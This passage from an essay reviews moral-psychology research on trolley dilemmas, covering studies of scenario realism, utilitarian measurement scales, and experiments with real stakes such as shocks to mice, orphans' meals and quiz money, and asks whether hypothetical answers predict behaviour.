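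Participants in the German study rated Footbridge the most absurd case, with a score of 5.9 out of 7. They still reported strongly negative feelings while judging it, averaging 2.3 on a scale where 1 meant "very negative".

In both studies, people tended to approve more of the proposed act when the dilemma was more realistic. Körner and Deutsch therefore advise researchers to stop using Footbridge. When a manipulation changes answers to Footbridge but not to other cases, psychologists usually say that it affects judgements about up-close violence. Körner and Deutsch suspect that the case's low realism may be responsible instead. The same doubt applies to the effect of the comedy clip. It applies less to Greene's comparison of the pole with the trapdoor, because both versions share the same unrealistic setting.

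But dilemmas differ in many ways besides realism, so a correlation across them is hard to interpret. The German participants, for example, rated Transplant among the three most lifelike trolley-type dilemmas, yet they gave the killing 1.6 out of 7 for appropriateness, the lowest score in the study. Perceived absurdity therefore doesn't explain why people refuse to let the surgeon operate.

A better test is to vary the realism of a single story, which the Covid-19 pandemic made possible. Carron, Blanc and Brigaud (2022), in *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment*, asked 140 French adults to imagine running a hospital department. Five new patients will die unless the reader takes oxygen from another patient, who is in critical condition and will die without it. Half the participants read a version about the coronavirus, and the others read one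 about a bacterium in the city's water and a shortage of antibiotics. The coronavirus group found their story more realistic, but both groups gave the same moral answers.

In a second experiment with 320 students, the researchers varied how plausible it was that the sacrifice would save the five. Some versions guaranteed that it would work and explained why nothing else would. Students who read these versions were more likely to say they would take the oxygen or antibiotics, but no more likely to call doing so appropriate.

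The antibiotics story was fairly believable. Participants in the first experiment rated whether it could happen, and the average was 4.4 out of 6. The study therefore compared a believable case with a very believable one, and it does not show how people judge a case as strange as Footbridge. Kneer and Hannikainen reported in 2021 that people were more willing to sacrifice one patient in a Covid-19 dilemma than to abandon one person in a burning house to save five others. Carron and colleagues point out that those stories differed in more than realism, since only one involved a medical decision.

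In *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas*, Carron, Brigaud and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of removing the story from three dilemmas, including Footbridge. Half of their 334 students read the usual paragraph for each dilemma, while the other half saw only the questions. The story did not change what students thought appropriate or how realistic they found the dilemma, but it made them think the sacrifice was more likely to succeed and made them more willing to say that they would carry it out. The test was mild because the Footbridge question itself mentioned the bridge, the stranger's large body, the trolley and the five workmen.

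In these experiments, a lifelike setting mattered less than whether people believed that the sacrifice would work. Greene and colleagues' estimates of success are consistent with this. A psychologist worried about artificiality might therefore do better to keep the trolley and replace the man with something that would actually stop it than to move the story to a hospital.

### Willingness to harm and concern for everyone

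Even a believable sacrificial dilemma would be about whether to harm someone. Psychologists often call a "yes" answer utilitarian, because utilitarians want the best overall result. But utilitarians also tend to think people should make large personal sacrifices for distant strangers, and no trolley case tests for that.

Guy Kahane and colleagues made this objection in *Beyond sacrificial harm* (2018), which treats willingness to harm for the greater good and impartial concern for everyone's well-being as separate dimensions. Their questionnaire, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, covers both. According to Carron and colleagues, one statement in it is that it is right to harm an innocent person if this is necessary to help several others, and another is that we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone with kidney failure. A person could easily agree with the first statement without being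 willing to donate a kidney.

The distinction helps make sense of the finding that people with more psychopathic traits are readier to accept the sacrifice in these dilemmas, since it would be odd to conclude that they care more about humanity. Conway, in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, agrees that the answers don't reveal who is a utilitarian, but he defends the dilemmas as a way to study the processes behind moral decisions. He proposes adding cases in which the harm does not produce a better result. A person who refuses to harm in both kinds of case shows an aversion to harm, while one whose answer depends on the result shows concern for outcomes. Studies that separate the two find that people with antisocial traits have less of both. Standard dilemmas can't reveal this because the harm always saves more people.

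Kahane replied to Conway in the same symposium that sacrificial dilemmas are only a small part of moral life. People also wonder whether to keep a promise to a friend that will hurt someone else, or whether to take a luxury cruise when the money could save lives. He thinks psychologists have yet to show that we can learn much about such choices from trolley cases. Conway answers that police officers, judges and hospital administrators regularly harm some people for the sake of others, so the processes behind these judgements are worth understanding even if they explain only part of morality.

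Kahane accepts that real sacrificial choices deserve study, but he doesn't see why anyone should study them with runaway trains. He points out that a doctor who actively killed one patient to save five would be committing murder. The case of the conjoined twins is closer to what he asks for, but a participant's answer to it would still give little idea of what she would give up for a stranger.

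## Do answers to trolley cases predict what people do?

Doubts about the realism of trolley cases would matter less if people's answers still predicted what they do. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) tested this by replacing the people on the tracks with mice and the trolley with an electric shock.

### Five mice or one

In the experiment, 208 Belgian students first rated online how appropriate it would be to sacrifice someone in ten trolley-style dilemmas. One or two weeks later they came to a laboratory one at a time and saw a shock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. The experimenter told each student that in 20 seconds the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. The students learned only afterwards that the machine never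 delivered a shock. The researchers used mice because human victims would have had to consent, and so would not have been unwilling.

Sixteen students did not turn up or withdrew, and 84% of the remaining 192 pressed the button. Another 83 students rated the same ten dilemmas and then only read about the mice. Of these, 66% said they would press the button.

The researchers think this result fits poorly with Greene's theory that emotion holds people back from sacrificing one to save several. A real mouse should stir more emotion than an imaginary one, and so make more people refuse. But the five mice in the other cage were real too, and pity for them would make people more willing to sacrifice the one.

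Students who approved more of sacrifice in the ten dilemmas were also more likely to say they would shock the imaginary mouse (odds ratio 2.14, where 1 would mean no relationship). For the choice between real mice, the odds ratio was 1.35, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.41). Questionnaires about psychopathic traits, empathy and enjoyment of hard thinking didn't predict the real choice either. However, students who approved more of sacrifice reported less doubt and discomfort about the real choice, and if they pressed the button, they pressed it sooner.

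The design made a link between answers and behaviour harder to find in the real condition. Only about 30 students refused to press, which leaves little variation to predict. The students who read about the mice did so straight after the ten dilemmas, when it was easy to be consistent, while those in the real condition had at least a week to forget their answers.

It's also unclear how real the choice seemed. Students were asked afterwards how sure they had been that no shock would come, and their answers averaged 55%. Only 12 had been certain, most had felt very uncomfortable, and the results were much the same when the sceptics were excluded. Still, many students seem to have pressed the button without knowing whether it would do anything.

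### The 2019 exchange

The study drew four commentaries, which Bostyn and Roets answered in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (2019). Evans and Brandt had pointed out that a significant link in one group and a non-significant link in another do not show that the two links differ. That requires testing the difference itself, and when Evans and Brandt did so, it was not significant.

Bostyn and Roets conceded that their data could not settle whether hypothetical answers predict hypothetical choices better than they predict real choices. The group that only read about the mice was so small that the test had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. They still thought a difference was more likely than not, and they stood by their claim that hypothetical answers have little value for predicting behaviour.

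Plunkett and Greene (2019) questioned that claim too, in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*. The students had rated both the sacrifice and the refusal in each dilemma. When Plunkett and Greene subtracted one rating from the other, the difference predicted the real choice at close to statistical significance (p = 0.077), and a Bayesian analysis did not support the absence of a link. Bostyn and Roets replied that subtraction loses information, because a student who thinks both options fine gets the same score as one who thinks both terrible. A study with so few refusals can't distinguish a weak link from none, whoever is right about the subtraction.

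Plunkett and Greene also thought that the mouse study was wrong to judge the dilemmas by how well they predict what individuals do. They compared the dilemmas to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. Psychologists use the illusion to learn how vision works, and nobody complains that it fails to predict who has good eyesight. Similarly, the contrast between Switch and Footbridge is meant to reveal processes that nearly everyone shares. It would do this even if everybody gave the same pair of answers and there were no differences between people to predict.

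This is a good reply to treating the dilemmas as a personality test, but it doesn't show whether people's actions, like their judgments, differ between Switch and Footbridge.

Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, argued that most trolley research is about moral judgement, which is worth studying whether or not people act on it. They also noted that participants in the mouse study were asked to predict whether they would press the button, but never whether pressing it was right. Białek and colleagues argued that few people ever face such a choice but most of us judge those who do, and that hypothetical dilemmas can help explain these judgements. Bostyn and Roets largely agreed, and said they had never meant to proclaim the death of trolley dilemmas.

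### Meals for orphans

Colman and colleagues had already run trolley experiments with real stakes. In one, published in 2014, five children in a Ugandan orphanage were about to lose a meal that the experimenters had allocated to them, and a participant could click a switch so that one other child lost a meal instead. Among British participants, 80% clicked when the meals were real, while 91% of those given a hypothetical version said they would. The figures for Chinese participants were 49% and 73%. Real stakes made people less willing to intervene, the opposite of the result with the mice.

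Another experiment with the meals, published in 2015, compared Switch with Footbridge. Participants watched an animation on a screen. In one version they could save the five meals by clicking a switch, and in the other only by dragging a photograph of the single child into the path of the threat. As usual, more people judged the act permissible in the switch version, but Colman and colleagues report no significant difference in how many people did it.

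They add that this doesn't prove there was no difference, and that participants' views about what was right were related to what they did. But if the result holds up, it is a bigger problem for Plunkett and Greene than the mouse study was, because it suggests that the contrast they find so informative may appear in people's judgments but not in their actions.

Bostyn and Roets doubt that the experiments with meals involve harm in the relevant sense. The children would have had no extra meals without the experiment, so they gained no matter what the participants chose. Any effect on the children also came weeks later and on another continent, whereas the mice were in the room with the participants.

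### Ten pounds in a quiz

*The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2014) reports an experiment at the University of Leicester in which some people competed in a computer quiz while others watched. The quiz stopped once six players had each won £10. Five of them would lose their money unless somebody pressed a button, in which case only the sixth would lose it. The experimenters then carried out one decision chosen at random. The players who stood to lose money were in the room, and nobody was deceived.

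Of the 58 people who had the button, 78% pressed it. Among observers who took a side, only 57% thought the person should press. On average, both groups rated pressing as slightly wrong. Gold and colleagues suggest that many people pressed the button while thinking they ought not to, or that people view the decision differently when it is theirs to make.

The researchers were mainly interested in the difference between Thomson's passenger and her bystander. In a separate online survey of 1,215 people, more thought that a passenger on the runaway train should divert it than thought a bystander should. When the researchers moved the story to a television game show with £200,000 at stake, the difference reversed, and people were more willing to let an audience member intervene than a contestant. In a hypothetical £10 version, the difference was in the same direction as in the game show but not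 quite statistically significant. It reversed again in the real £10 quiz, where 67% of observers who took a side thought a player should press the button, compared with 47% for an audience member.

The same small game seems to have produced opposite judgements on paper and in person. However, the quiz result only just reached statistical significance, and ratings of right and wrong did not differ between the two roles.

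### Painful shocks to people

Bostyn later repeated the shock experiment with human victims and real shocks. The first version of the preprint, *Beyond Hypotheticals* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2024), covers 438 participants. A later version, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, covers two studies and 794 participants.

In the experiment Bostyn describes in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, participants first answered a set of hypothetical dilemmas, including one about bombing a terrorist hideout next to a kindergarten. Two weeks later they entered a room where three people sat with electrodes on their wrists, two of whom were about to receive a safe but painful shock. The participant could do nothing, or could walk up to the third person, look them in the eye and press a button on their shoulder so that that person got the shock instead. The three people were working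 with the researchers, but they did feel the pain.

This time the hypothetical answers did predict behaviour, "moderately" according to the preprint's abstract, though Bostyn's essay calls the connection "only very modest". Neither gives a number, which matters because a correlation of 0.3 would be respectable for a single yes-or-no choice, but one of 0.1 would be useless for predicting what any particular person will do.

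The researchers also varied whether participants had to come close to the person they shocked or could act from a distance. Like the photographs of the orphans, this made no significant difference to what people did, and neither did the sex of the potential victims.

After watching the shocks, participants faced the same choice again with the same three people. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more fairly. "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before," one explained. Others gave reasons that fit neither of the usual labels, "utilitarian" and "deontological". Some thought pain was easier to bear in company, so the person sitting alone deserved protection. Some didn't want to be responsible for choosing a victim and preferred to leave it to fate. Fried had complained that trolley cases present every choice as a one-off. Here, repeating the choice just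 once led participants to consider how fairly the pain was shared across rounds, which the standard cases leave out.

Bostyn writes that knowing people's first decision "told us nothing" about their second. This can be true even though about two-thirds of participants in the preprint made the same choice twice. Suppose that in each round 80% of people choose to shock the single person, and that the two choices are independent. Then 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, will choose the shock the first time but not the second, and another 16% will do the reverse. In total, 32% will switch, which is close to the share who actually switched.

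If only half of the participants had acted in each round, and their two choices had been independent, 50% would have switched. A switching rate of one-third would then show that the first choice predicted the second fairly well. Bostyn's statement therefore depends on how many people acted in each round as well as on how many switched.

The switching rate alone is weak evidence that the first round changed anybody's mind, because people who decided afresh each time, with the same 80% chance of acting, would switch just as often. What participants said about fairness is better evidence, although people can invent reasons for a choice after making it.

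### Do real trolley choices predict anything else?

*Ends versus Means* (Bénabou, Falk and Henkel, 2024) raised the stakes without shocks by giving participants a choice between one real life and three. The lives were statistical, meaning that the decision could be expected to save or cost that many people, though nobody could say which ones. About a quarter of participants refused to sacrifice the one, and the proportion was the same when the lives were hypothetical.

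The experiments with a direct comparison therefore disagree about what real stakes do:

| What the one stood to lose | Intervened for real | Said they would intervene |
|---|---|---|
| A mouse's freedom from a shock (Bostyn and colleagues) | 84% | 66% |
| A child's meal, British participants (Colman and colleagues) | 80% | 91% |
| A child's meal, Chinese participants (Colman and colleagues) | 49% | 73% |
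| A statistical life (Bénabou and colleagues) | about 75% | about 75% |

Colman and colleagues think that calm people may misjudge how they will choose when agitated. That could explain why hypothetical and real choices differed in the case of the mice, but it would explain a difference in the opposite direction equally well. Because the results vary so much, nobody can predict real choices by adjusting the figures for hypothetical ones.

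Bénabou and colleagues also had 593 people, mostly students, play eleven other games with real consequences. In one, participants could trigger a €15 donation to children with cancer only by lying to another participant. In another, they had to pay a bribe. Trolley choices had a small correlation of 0.16 with choices in the lying game and no significant correlation with choices in the other ten. This is surprising if people who refuse to sacrifice one life for three do so on principle, because they might then be expected to refuse to lie or bribe for a good cause.

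This result casts more doubt than the mouse study does on using trolley cases to predict behaviour. Even real trolley choices hardly predicted how the same people would behave when a different principle was at stake, which suggests that answers to trolley cases don't fail to predict conduct only because they are hypothetical. By contrast, people who gave generously in one game tended to be generous in others, so behaviour in such games isn't always erratic.

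Dickinson (2026) reports more encouraging evidence in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*. He recruited 301 people who had answered hypothetical trolley dilemmas four or five years earlier and gave them new ones with other participants' $1 bonuses at stake. Their old answers significantly predicted their new choices. However, the two tasks were very alike. Both also included easy cases, such as whether to divert the trolley onto an empty track, so some of the link may come from people who answered carelessly both times.

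Dickinson's participants made 15 choices each, an advantage over most of this research. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, call the evidence on prediction "rather mixed" and point out that many studies measure the hypothetical answer and the real behaviour only once each. One choice is a poor measure of a person's general tendencies, just as one exam question is of what a student knows. Some of the failures to predict behaviour may therefore come from bad measurement.

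### Judging and doing

The evidence gives little reason to use answers to trolley cases to predict what people will do. For example, a hospital should not use its staff's answers to the footbridge case to predict how they will ration ventilators.

Trolley cases may still reveal what people think is right, even if their answers don't predict what they do, because people often do things they believe are wrong. Figures on tax evasion, for example, don't measure how many people think it is acceptable. A student who called such sacrifices wrong and then pressed the button may have changed her mind when she saw the mice, panicked as the timer ran down, or acted against a view she still held. The researchers didn't ask whether pressing was right, so their results can't distinguish these possibilities.

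To challenge trolley cases as a guide to moral opinion, an experimenter would have to compare people's judgements of an act on paper with their judgements when they see it happen. If they condemn it on paper but approve of it when they see it, the answer on paper may not be what they really think. The quiz comes closest of these experiments to making that comparison, and it offers only weak evidence that judgements change in this way.

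Even if seeing the victims clearly changed people's judgements, philosophers would still have to decide which judgement to trust. The sight might make someone notice what she had overlooked, or it might upset her too much to think. Gold and colleagues note that some psychologists want to study moral judgement in real, emotionally charged situations, while Greene has warned against relying on "alarm bell" emotions in moral argument.

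The experiments with real stakes are also artificial. Researchers can't kill anyone, so they use brief pain, missed meals and small sums of money, and a person who would redirect a shock might still refuse to redirect a trolley. The problem is worst for Footbridge. Dragging a photograph across a screen or pressing a button on someone's shoulder is very unlike pushing a man to his death. If people do these things as readily as they flick a switch, that may be because the experiments left out whatever makes the push so repellent. The participants who switched in order to share the pain could do so only because the harm was small enough to take in turns, and death can't be shared that way.
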